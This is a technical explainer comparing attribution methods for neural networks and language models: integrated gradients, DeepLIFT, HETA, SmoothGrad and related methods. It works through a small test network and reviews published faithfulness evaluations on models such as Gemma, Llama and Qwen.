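The same proof works for any path from $x'$ to $x$, so completeness doesn't determine how the inputs share the credit. If we raise $i_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raise $i_2$, the first input gets 1 and the second gets 0, and the opposite order reverses these scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. The score of 0.5 therefore comes partly from a fairness rule, and no experiment on the network could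 show that 0.5 is right and 0.6 is wrong.

Sharing credit also lowers each input's score. If ten inputs were each enough to produce the output, each would score 0.1, and all ten could look unimportant in a heatmap.

### How many steps the average needs

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} \approx (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} g_{t,i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

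With ten points, only the first four fall on the sloped part of the test network's output. The fifth falls exactly on the kink, where software usually sets the ReLU's gradient to zero. Each input therefore scores 0.4 instead of 0.5.

The error can be much larger when the output rises sharply. The table shows the score for the unit $\tanh(ux)$ at $x = 1$ with a zero reference, where the exact score is 1.00. The formula above takes the gradient at the end of each step, but taking it at the midpoint requires the same amount of computation.

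| Steps | $u = 8$, end of step | $u = 8$, middle | $u = 64$, end of step | $u = 64$, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00007 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Once the steps are small enough, the end-of-step formula falls short by about $u/2m$, so getting within 5% takes about 80 steps for $u = 8$ and 640 for $u = 64$. With midpoints, about 5 steps are enough for $u = 8$ and about 40 for $u = 64$.

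*Axiomatic Attribution* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of $S(x) - S(x')$, but its LSTM translation system needed 100 to 1,000. It recommends comparing the two and using more steps if they differ. This check catches errors like those in the table, but a more accurate sum doesn't necessarily mean a better ranking. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raising the number of steps for a BERT sentiment classifier from 50 to 250 shrank the gap from 0.304 to 0.055 but hardly changed the faithfulness scores.

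### Flat stretches of the path

In the test network, the flat half of the path adds nothing to the scores because every derivative there is zero. In a larger network, the output can also be flat because large positive and negative contributions cancel, and those contributions still enter the scores.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters in three image classifiers. They split the path where the logit first reached 90% of its total change and computed the scores for each part separately. By completeness, the scores from the second part add up to only 10% of the change, but their L2 norm was larger than that of the scores from the first part. The table gives averages over 2,500 images.

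| Network | Position of the cut along the path | Norm of second part ÷ norm of first | Faithfulness, first part only | Faithfulness, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 |

The faithfulness measure compares removing the lowest-ranked pixels first with removing the highest-ranked first, and higher scores are better. Rankings from the flat second part alone scored much worse, at 0.157 for Inception-v3. The flat part matters partly because it is so long: for Inception-v3, it is about 2.6 times as long as the rising part, which is close to the ratio of the norms.

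Miglani and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the usual scores with *Split IG*, which keeps only the first part of the path. Its drawback follows from the formula, because its scores equal those that integrated gradients would give for the input at the cut. For Inception-v3, that input is a blend of about 28% original image and 72% plain grey, so the scores explain the network's output on the blend and leave out whatever the network does only with the full image.

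Large scores from a flat stretch aren't always noise, either. Suppose we add two inputs to the test network, so that the output is $\min(1, i_1 + i_2) + 3i_3 - 3i_4$, and set all four inputs to 1. The curve is flat after $\alpha = 0.5$ because the first term has reached its cap and the last two cancel. Integrated gradients gives $i_3$ and $i_4$ scores of 3 and −3, which match occlusion. Split IG would stop at $\alpha = 0.45$ and give them 1.35 and −1.35.

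The flat stretch made the rankings worse in these three classifiers, but the experiments included no language models. Plotting $S$ and the size of the gradient along the path, as Miglani and colleagues also recommend, shows whether a given prediction has this problem.

### Points that are not words

A straight line between two embeddings passes through vectors that belong to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at these points may be unreliable, because the model never received such vectors in training. Their alternative builds a path that stays closer to the vocabulary:

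1. Start at the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment to lie between the word and the reference in every dimension.
3. Make that adjustment, and use the result as the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the chosen neighbour until the path has enough points.

The score is again a sum of gradients times steps, but now the steps have different sizes:

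$$\sum_k g_{t,i}(x^k)\,\big(x^{k+1}_{t,i} - x^k_{t,i}\big)$$

For a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, this reduced the average distance between a point on the path and the nearest real word from 0.669 to 0.460. Most of the points still aren't words because of the adjustment in the third step.

Large, uneven steps also make the sum a poor approximation to the integral. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured the gap between the scores' total and the true change in output. The median gap for Sanyal and Ren's method ranged from 30% to 110% across eight combinations of model, dataset and target. Sinha Roy and Kundu's version places evenly spaced points on the straight line and replaces each with an adjusted nearby word. This reduced the median gaps to 15–31%, still well above 5%.

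It's also unclear whether a path that passes near words helps. Sanyal and Ren found that their method usually beat ordinary integrated gradients when the reference was the padding token, which fills unused positions in a batch of texts. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, which used the mask token as the reference, the ordinary method beat Sanyal and Ren's in 26 of 27 comparisons. Sinha Roy and Kundu changed both the path and the reference. Their scores for ordinary integrated gradients on one dataset are identical to Sanyal and Ren's scores with the padding token, but their own method uses the mask token. Their improvement may therefore come from the reference rather than the path.

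*Sequential Integrated Gradients* raises another objection to the straight line, which is that moving every word at once can create a sentence with a different meaning, even if each point lies close to a word. Its method moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding, leaving the others unchanged.

By completeness, a word's score is then

$$S(x) - S(x \text{ with that word masked})$$

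This is occlusion with the mask token as the reference. One forward pass gives the exact value, whereas the paper approximates it with 10 or 50 gradient evaluations per word. The method's strong results are therefore good evidence for occlusion but little evidence for integrating gradients. Like occlusion, it gives both inputs of the test network a score of zero at $(1, 1)$.

### The choice of reference

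With a reference of $(0.25, 0.25)$, the test network's output rises from 0.5 to 1 along the path to the input, and integrated gradients gives each input 0.25. With a reference of $(0.5, 0.5)$, the output is 1 along the whole path, so both inputs score zero. Integrated gradients therefore misses the same credit as the local gradient when the reference is on the same plateau as the input.

Pramanik and colleagues present a case like this as a failure of integrated gradients. Their function is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with the reference at $(-1, -1)$ and the input at $(0, 0)$. The function is zero along the whole path, so both inputs get a score of zero, but there is also no change in output to explain. The example shows that the reference was a poor choice, since no method that satisfies completeness could give both inputs positive scores.

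*Axiomatic Attribution* recommends a reference that contains no signal and gives an output close to zero. It adds that a near-zero output isn't enough, because a carefully altered picture of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed with that picture as the reference would include its features.

Sinha Roy and Kundu checked the first condition for two special tokens. The model's output was 0.07 for a sequence of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. For a single token, the output was 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding, so the mask token was close to neutral only in the longer input. A proposed reference is therefore worth testing at the length of the actual prompt.

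### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids the long path by comparing just two runs of the network, one on the input and one on the reference. For each unit it records the difference $\Delta$ between the two activations. It then passes *multipliers* backwards in place of derivatives. If $C_{x \to t}$ is the part of $\Delta t$ that the method attributes to $x$, the multiplier is

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}$$

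Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers with the same kind of chain rule that backpropagation uses for derivatives:

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For a function of one variable, such as a ReLU or tanh, the *Rescale rule* sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$, the average slope between the two activations, which can be large even where the local slope is zero. If $\Delta x$ is very small, the method uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

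In the test network, let $z = 1 - i_1 - i_2$ be the sum inside the ReLU:

| Quantity | At the reference | At the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ and $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $z$ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| $h = \max(0, z)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $y = 1 - h$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to $z$ is −1, from $z$ to $h$ it is $(-1)/(-2) = 0.5$, and from $h$ to $y$ it is −1. Their product is 0.5, and each input changed by 1, so each input scores 0.5. Both scores would be 0 if we used the ordinary derivative from $z$ to $h$, which is 0.

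Rescale agrees with integrated gradients when the network applies a single nonlinear function to a weighted sum, because both then use the same average slope, but the two can differ in deeper networks.

### When one input cancels another

As in the earlier example with two DNA motifs, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give no credit to the larger input when a network computes the smaller of the two:

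$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2)$$

At $(5, 3)$, the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second contributes 3. Integrated gradients also gives 0 and 3.

The *RevealCancel rule* treats the forces that push a unit up separately from those that push it down. Here $i_1$ pushes the ReLU's input up by 5 and $i_2$ pushes it down by 3. The rule averages the effect of each push over both possible orders:

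- **The upward push.** If it comes first, the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 5. If it comes second, the output rises from 0 to 2. The average is 3.5.
- **The downward push.** If it comes first, it has no effect, because the output is already 0. If it comes second, the output falls from 5 to 2. The average is −1.5.

The first input therefore scores $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$, and the second also scores 1.5. These scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and average each participant's effect over all orders of arrival. *Axiomatic Attribution* considers a similar example and calls the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Giving all the credit to the smaller input identifies the one that limits the output, while an equal split reflects that the output requires both.

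In the test network at $(1, 1)$, both inputs push the ReLU down, so RevealCancel gives the same 0.5 each as Rescale.

RevealCancel can also assign nonzero scores to inputs when the output does not change. Suppose a ReLU receives $x_1 - x_2$, where both inputs are 1 and their reference values are 0. The ReLU outputs 0 for both the input and the reference, but RevealCancel assigns 0.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. If the inputs are only noise, these scores are noise too. For DNA models, Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner results by using Rescale in the layers that detect motifs and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer.

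They also tested the methods on handwritten digits by erasing the pixels that should most help to turn one digit into another. RevealCancel worked best. Integrated gradients can recover credit lost to saturation, but they did about as well as gradient-times-input in this test, so the researchers concluded that saturation is uncommon in that network.

### Two networks with the same function

DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes its function. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only gradients, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines this property, *implementation invariance*, to mean that attributions depend only on the network's mapping from inputs to outputs.

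*Axiomatic Attribution* gives a counterexample for DeepLIFT:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. With a reference of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(3, 1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the scores are as follows.

| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
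|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

In $f$, the threshold of 1 applies after the two inputs are combined, so the final ReLU halves both contributions. In $g$, the threshold applies only to $x_1$, which reduces the contribution of $x_1$ from 3 to 2 and leaves that of $x_2$ at −1.

*Axiomatic Attribution* explains the problem by stating that the chain rule fails for finite differences. Its formula doesn't show this, because with a single intermediate value $h$ the differences cancel:

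$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta g} = \frac{\Delta f}{\Delta g}$$

The problem arises when several inputs feed into one nonlinear unit. DeepLIFT then has to divide one finite change among them, and the division depends on where the network combines them. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) similarly traces the problem to rules that depend on the activation functions.

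How much this matters depends on the purpose. Training can arrive at either $f$ or $g$ by chance, and that shouldn't change the answer for someone who wants to know how a loan decision depends on income. But the difference between $f$ and $g$ is informative for someone studying a network's internal mechanism.

DeepLIFT is also limited in practice because it needs a rule for every operation. The original rules cover weighted sums and functions of one variable, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to apply the method to recurrent networks. The products and normalisation layers in transformers need further rules, while integrated gradients works wherever backpropagation does.

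### HETA

HETA is a 2026 method for language models that combines curvature with masking. Pramanik and colleagues score token $i$ as

$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta\, H_i + \gamma\, K_i)$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$. The three components are:

- **Attention flow, $M_i$.** This follows attention from the token to the position where the model makes its prediction, and weights each path by the size of the value vectors. The weights add up to 1 across the prompt.
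- **Curvature, $H_i$.** This estimates the size of the second derivatives of the next token's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding.
- **Information, $K_i$.** This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the token is masked.

HETA's curvature term is zero at $(1, 1)$ in the test network because the function is flat there, as on any plateau. Its information term is also zero, because masking either input alone changes nothing. Both inputs therefore score zero regardless of the attention flow. At $(2, 0)$, the information term does detect $i_1$. So HETA handles plateaus the same way occlusion does, and it fails on redundancy for the same reason.

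The curvature term also misses interactions between tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues say that it captures them. Their estimator uses only the second derivatives among one token's own cells, while interactions would appear in the second derivatives that involve two different tokens.

Soft-NC measures how far the output distribution moves when parts of the input are removed according to their attribution scores, and higher is better. On a dataset of long-range word associations, HETA's reported Soft-NC scores were between 9.9 and 10.8 on four models, while the best alternative for each model scored between 1.55 and 2.15.

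The paper's own alignment metric, DSA, has a serious problem. Each test prompt joins an irrelevant story passage to a science passage that contains the answer. The metric is the share of attribution on relevant tokens in the science passage, minus the share on the story:

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{\text{science}} A_i - \sum_{\text{story}} A_i$$

The definition of DSA scales the scores to add up to 1, and HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA must lie between −1 and 1. The paper reports values of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, which can't come from that definition, and it describes no other scaling that would explain them. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the DSA results are not evidence that HETA works better.

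Other numbers are also inconsistent. The main results for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, give Soft-NC scores of 10.3, 9.2 and 3.8 on three datasets, which average 7.8, but the ablation study reports an average of 9.78 for the same model and datasets.

The run times also look too short. The paper reports 455 seconds for 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens on one A100 GPU. Masking each token separately takes about 500 forward passes per prompt, or roughly 10 seconds at the GPU's maximum speed. Even if the software reuses the computation for the tokens before the masked one, 1,000 prompts should take more than an hour, without counting the time to compute second derivatives.

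More conventional tests in the paper's appendix show a much smaller lead for HETA. When tokens are removed in order of their attribution scores, HETA gets 0.60 on GPT-J, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative and 0.52 for integrated gradients. This is a more plausible estimate of its advantage, but it comes from one model and one dataset.

### Averaging over noise

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the input many times and average the resulting gradients:

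$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input helps when the gradient is jagged. The function $x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between 0 and 2. Averaging over 50 noisy copies gives a slope close to 1, which describes the function much better. Averaging helps less on a wide plateau, because a noisy copy has a nonzero gradient only if the noise moves it past the edge. For images, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the input's range. In the test network at $(1, 1)$, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ takes the sum of the inputs below 1 in only about 0.02% of samples, so the average gradient is about 0.0002. With $\sigma = 1$, about 24% of samples would leave the plateau, but the noise would then be as large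 as the inputs. Smilkov and colleagues treat saturation as a separate problem and point to methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to address it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, use similar texts from the dataset instead of noisy copies, partly because a reference token is hard to define. They add credit to a word if similar words have large gradients in those texts. This can recover credit for a saturated word when the model is less saturated on the similar texts, but the added credit reflects the model's predictions for those texts and may not apply to the original.

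### The methods compared

The table assumes a prompt of $n$ tokens and $m$ steps along a path. The last two columns give the scores for $i_1$ and $i_2$ in the test network with a zero reference. At $(2, 0)$ one input is on a plateau, and at $(1, 1)$ the two inputs are redundant.

| Method | Cost | Reference input | Completeness | Plateau, $(2, 0)$ | Redundancy, $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
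| Gradient-times-input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Always zero | Only for some networks | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient averaged over noise | About 50 forward and backward passes | None | No | About 0 and 0 | About 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | $n + 1$ forward passes | Needed | Only for some networks | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | $n \times m$ forward and backward passes | Needed | For each token separately | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
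| HETA | $n + 1$ forward passes, plus second derivatives for each token | Needed for masking | No | Positive and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ forward and backward passes, often 20 to 300 | Needed | Yes, with enough steps | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | 2 forward passes and 1 modified backward pass | Needed | Yes | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

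## How faithful are the scores on language models?

In a network with two inputs, we can work out by hand which inputs the output depends on. Nobody can do this for a language model with billions of parameters, so researchers test attribution scores indirectly. They remove tokens in order of their scores and measure how the output changes. They call the scores *faithful* if these changes match the scores.

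Gradient-times-input does badly in many of these tests. Saturation explains only some of this, and the tests have flaws of their own.

### Removing tokens in order

The two most common measures are *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. To compute comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the highest-scoring token, then the two highest, and so on until no tokens are left. They average the fall in the model's output $f$ over all $N$ steps and divide by the original output:

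$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N f(x)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[f(x) - f(x_{\text{without top } i})\big]$$

Sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-scoring tokens first. A good method therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Edin and colleagues remove a token by replacing its embedding with that of a space.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) explains that using both measures helps separate necessary evidence from nearly sufficient evidence. Suppose only two of the five words in a prompt matter, and the output is 1 if the model has the information it needs and 0 otherwise. The table compares a case where either word is enough with one where the model needs both.

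| Ranking of the two words | Either is enough: comprehensiveness | Either is enough: sufficiency | Both needed: comprehensiveness | Both needed: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| One first, one last | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both last | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If either of two words is enough for the model's prediction, a ranking that finds only one of them gets the best possible sufficiency score, but its comprehensiveness score is no better than if it had found neither. If the model needs both words, the same ranking gets a perfect comprehensiveness score, and only its sufficiency score shows that it missed a word.

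Comparing the two measures also shows whether a ranking is better than chance. Reversing a ranking swaps its comprehensiveness and its sufficiency, so a random ranking has the same expected value on both. If a method's comprehensiveness is *lower* than its sufficiency, removing its lowest-ranked tokens hurts the model's prediction more than removing its highest-ranked ones, so the ranking is backwards.

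### Seven language models

Edin and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets: yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), two sets of claims to check against a document, film reviews, tweets, and posts that may contain hate speech. Each dataset had 199 to 300 examples, and their average length ranged from 78 tokens for the tweets to 1,184 for BoolQ.

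On BoolQ, gradient-times-input scored 0.09 for comprehensiveness on Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.51 for integrated gradients. On Llama-3.1 8B the two methods were almost equal, at 0.39 and 0.40. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B gradient-times-input scored higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.00.

The next table shows the published results averaged over the six datasets. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency. Only AttnLRP and GIM change the backward pass through attention. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma.

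| Model | Gradient-times-input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14, 0.56 | 0.55, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.45 | – | 0.56, 0.13 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.41 | – | 0.42, 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35, 0.62 | 0.32, 0.52 | 0.36, 0.59 | 0.65, 0.31 | 0.68, 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46, 0.59 | 0.59, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.73, 0.39 | 0.73, 0.36 |
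| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.59 | 0.46, 0.74 | 0.65, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41, 0.62 | 0.07, 0.68 | 0.34, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.27 | 0.70, 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57, 0.64 | 0.56, 0.61 | 0.49, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.51 | 0.69, 0.40 |

Gradient-times-input did worse than chance on every model. Of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, comprehensiveness was lower than sufficiency in 38 for gradient-times-input, 38 for DeepLIFT, 23 for integrated gradients and none for GIM.

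On the Gemma models, reversing the gradient-times-input ranking would make it about as good as GIM. For Gemma-2 2B, the reversed ranking would score 0.56 and 0.14, compared with 0.56 and 0.13 for GIM. The attribution scores therefore contain a lot of information about which tokens matter, but with the wrong sign. Saturation is an unlikely cause, because it moves a decisive token's score towards zero, which would usually put the token in the middle of the ranking rather than at the bottom. But the problem may involve only a few tokens. If replacing one token breaks the model, a ranking that puts this token last will do very badly even if it orders the others well.

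This could also explain the strange result for integrated gradients on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets. The output hardly changed until almost every token had been removed. The failure looks specific to that model, so it isn't good evidence that averaging the gradient generally makes scores worse.

If saturation were the main problem, we would expect integrated gradients to be consistently better than gradient-times-input. Integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness in 26 of the 42 combinations, equal comprehensiveness in 3 and lower in 13. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found a clearer advantage on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its overall score is the difference between two masking tests. Integrated gradients scored 14.6 on factual recall, compared with 8.7 for gradient-times-input. The scores were 61.6 and 29.2 on reading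 comprehension, and 11.1 and 1.7 on film reviews.

GIM's advantage over gradient-times-input may come partly from its choice of reference rather than its backward pass. GIM measures each token against the embedding of a space, which the test also uses to replace removed tokens, while gradient-times-input measures against zero.

### How much of the weakness is saturation?

Edin and colleagues also removed GIM's three corrections one at a time. On BoolQ with Gemma-2 2B, removing the correction for products lowered comprehensiveness from 0.59 to 0.09, while removing the softmax correction lowered it only to 0.53. The other models show a similar pattern when we average over the six datasets.

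| Model | Full GIM | Without product correction | Without frozen normalisation | Without softmax correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Only the softmax correction, of the three, targets saturation, and removing it barely changes the average. Much of the weakness of plain gradients on these models must therefore have other causes, and the largest seems to be double counting at products. Double counting compounds with depth. GIM halves the gradient at each product, so an ordinary gradient gives a path through ten products 1,024 times as much weight as GIM does.

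But the ablation doesn't show that saturation is rare. In the earlier example of two similar positions, GIM's softmax correction recovered only a small part of the effect, so the correction could make little difference even if many heads were saturated. Removing one correction at a time is also a form of occlusion, so it underestimates corrections whose effects overlap. Testing the softmax correction without the other two would help settle this.

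### Earlier evaluations

Gradients did better in early studies of text classifiers. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT on three datasets. They averaged several measures, including faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, and concluded that gradient-based methods were the best overall.

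That conclusion depended on how they reduced each token's values to one score. On BERT, with a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, gradient-times-input scored 0.80 when they took the L2 norm of the products, which discards the sign, but 0.36 when they took the mean. The mean is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks tokens in the same order. On film reviews, the mean scored 0.43, worse than random scores at 0.52.

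*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) tested saliency methods on models that predict the next word. When a model predicted a singular or plural verb, the test checked whether the noun with the highest score matched the verb in number. On newspaper text, the dot product passed in 45% of cases for an LSTM and 55% for a transformer, while integrated gradients passed in 82% and 73%. The test measures *plausibility*, or agreement with human expectations. A method can fail it and still describe the model correctly, because the model may use other clues.

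*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* avoided this problem by planting artificial tokens that determined the label in some of the training examples. The trained models classified new examples with these tokens almost perfectly, while models that had never seen the tokens in training did no better than chance, so the trained models must have relied on them. With a single planted token, gradient-times-input always ranked it first on an LSTM. On BERT, it ranked the token first in only 29–59% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the L2 norm of the gradient did so in 99%.

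This is good evidence that the failure on BERT was not due to saturation. If the function had been flat in the direction of the planted token, that token's gradient would have been small, but it was usually the largest in the text. Multiplying by the input caused the failure, which fits the earlier finding that normalisation can make the gradient almost perpendicular to the embedding. Integrated gradients with a zero reference had the same precision as gradient-times-input, to two decimal places, in all nine settings. Normalisation can explain this too, since shrinking the embeddings hardly changes what BERT's later layers receive. With the mask token as the reference and the logit as the target, integrated gradients found the single planted token in 69–99% of cases.

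These studies suggested using the gradient norm for BERT classifiers. Newer results on generative models favour methods that correct the backward pass, and researchers now also question the tests themselves.

### Soft removal

Removing whole tokens in order uses only their ranking. Soft tests also use the size of the scores, which must lie between 0 and 1. For each token, the test randomly decides whether to keep its embedding or replace it with zeros, and the probability depends on the score $s_i$. The test then measures the distance $D$ between the model's next-word probabilities before and after, and compares it with the distance $D_0$ for an all-zero input:

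$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

For $D_{\text{keep}}$, each token stays with probability $s_i$, so Soft-NS is a kind of sufficiency test. For $D_{\text{remove}}$, each token is removed with probability $s_i$, as in a comprehensiveness test. Higher is better for both measures.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that methods do better on measures such as Soft-NS when they give high scores to many words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132, while gradient-times-input kept 19 and had a Soft-NS of 0.086. The random scores did better because they kept more of the review, even though they contained no information about which words mattered.

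The measures can also be hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues reported a Soft-NC of about 10 for HETA. If they used this definition, then since the distance $D$ can't exceed 1, zeroing the whole prompt typically moved the prediction by only about a tenth of the maximum.

Huang and Chan fix the bias by raising every score to a power, chosen so that the average score is the same for all methods. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The order is unchanged, but the share of words the test is expected to keep rises from 37% to 53%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the curve.

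Huang and Chan ran the corrected tests on a Llama model and a Mistral model, with five datasets each. On the sufficiency test, gradient-times-input averaged 0.50 on one model and 0.47 on the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. On the comprehensiveness test, it averaged 0.88 and 0.49, compared with 0.78 and 0.50 for random scores, so on one model it was no better than random. Integrated gradients was within about 0.01 of gradient-times-input in all four comparisons, but they used only 16 steps, which may be too few.

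Gradient-times-input looks better in Huang and Chan's results than in Edin's, possibly because the tests treat signs differently. Huang and Chan computed their scores with Inseq. If they took a norm, as Inseq's developers did in their translation study, a decisive token with a large negative score would still count as important.

Even with the correction, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half the words. Huang and Chan say it is unclear why. The model may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or the methods may put their top-ranked words in the wrong order.

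### Comparison with random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare every explanation with random ones. They keep the top-scoring 20% of tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction survives. They repeat this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance. These are their results for gradients when they deleted the other tokens:

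| Task | GPT-2 | LFM2 | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 56.0 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 46.0 | 55.4 | 47.4 | 40.5 |
| Long reviews | 42.6 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 91.4 | 78.4 | 70.2 |
| Sentence inference | 29.5 | 45.3 | 83.7 | 97.2 | 53.9 | 50.7 | 55.2 |
| News topics | 48.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 39.1 |

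Gradients did worse than chance in 14 of these 28 cases, and attention weights in 4. Basu and Chakraborty found that in such cases the gradient often scored function words at the start of a sentence higher than words that mattered for the task. But gradients did very well in a few cases, so a single average would hide how much the results vary.

The results also depend on how the test removes tokens. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the win rate for gradients was 53% when the test deleted tokens but 22% when it replaced them with a marker for unknown words. On sentence inference with Llama-3.2, the choice reversed the ranking of attention and gradients. The win rate for attention was 86% when the test deleted tokens but 43% when it replaced them with words from other examples, while the rate for gradients stayed at about 83%.

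GPT-2's win rate for gradients also varied with the wording of the sentence inference prompt, at 15%, 24% and 69% for three versions. However, GPT-2 got only 31–34% of these questions right, and guessing among three answers would get about 33%, so the scores were for answers that were close to guesses.

### Long answers

Many of these tests cover explanations of a single word or label, but people often want to explain a whole paragraph. The usual approach is to compute scores for each generated token and add them up. Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that this misses any influence that passes through earlier parts of the answer.

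Suppose a model copies a fact from the prompt into its reasoning, then relies on the copy to write its conclusion. An attribution method might give the copy 80% of the conclusion's score and the original fact none. Walker and Ewetz trace the copy's 80% back to the prompt. Across several models and datasets, this improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40% on average.

To keep the calculation stable, the method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It therefore can't recover a decisive token that the underlying attribution method scores as zero or negative.

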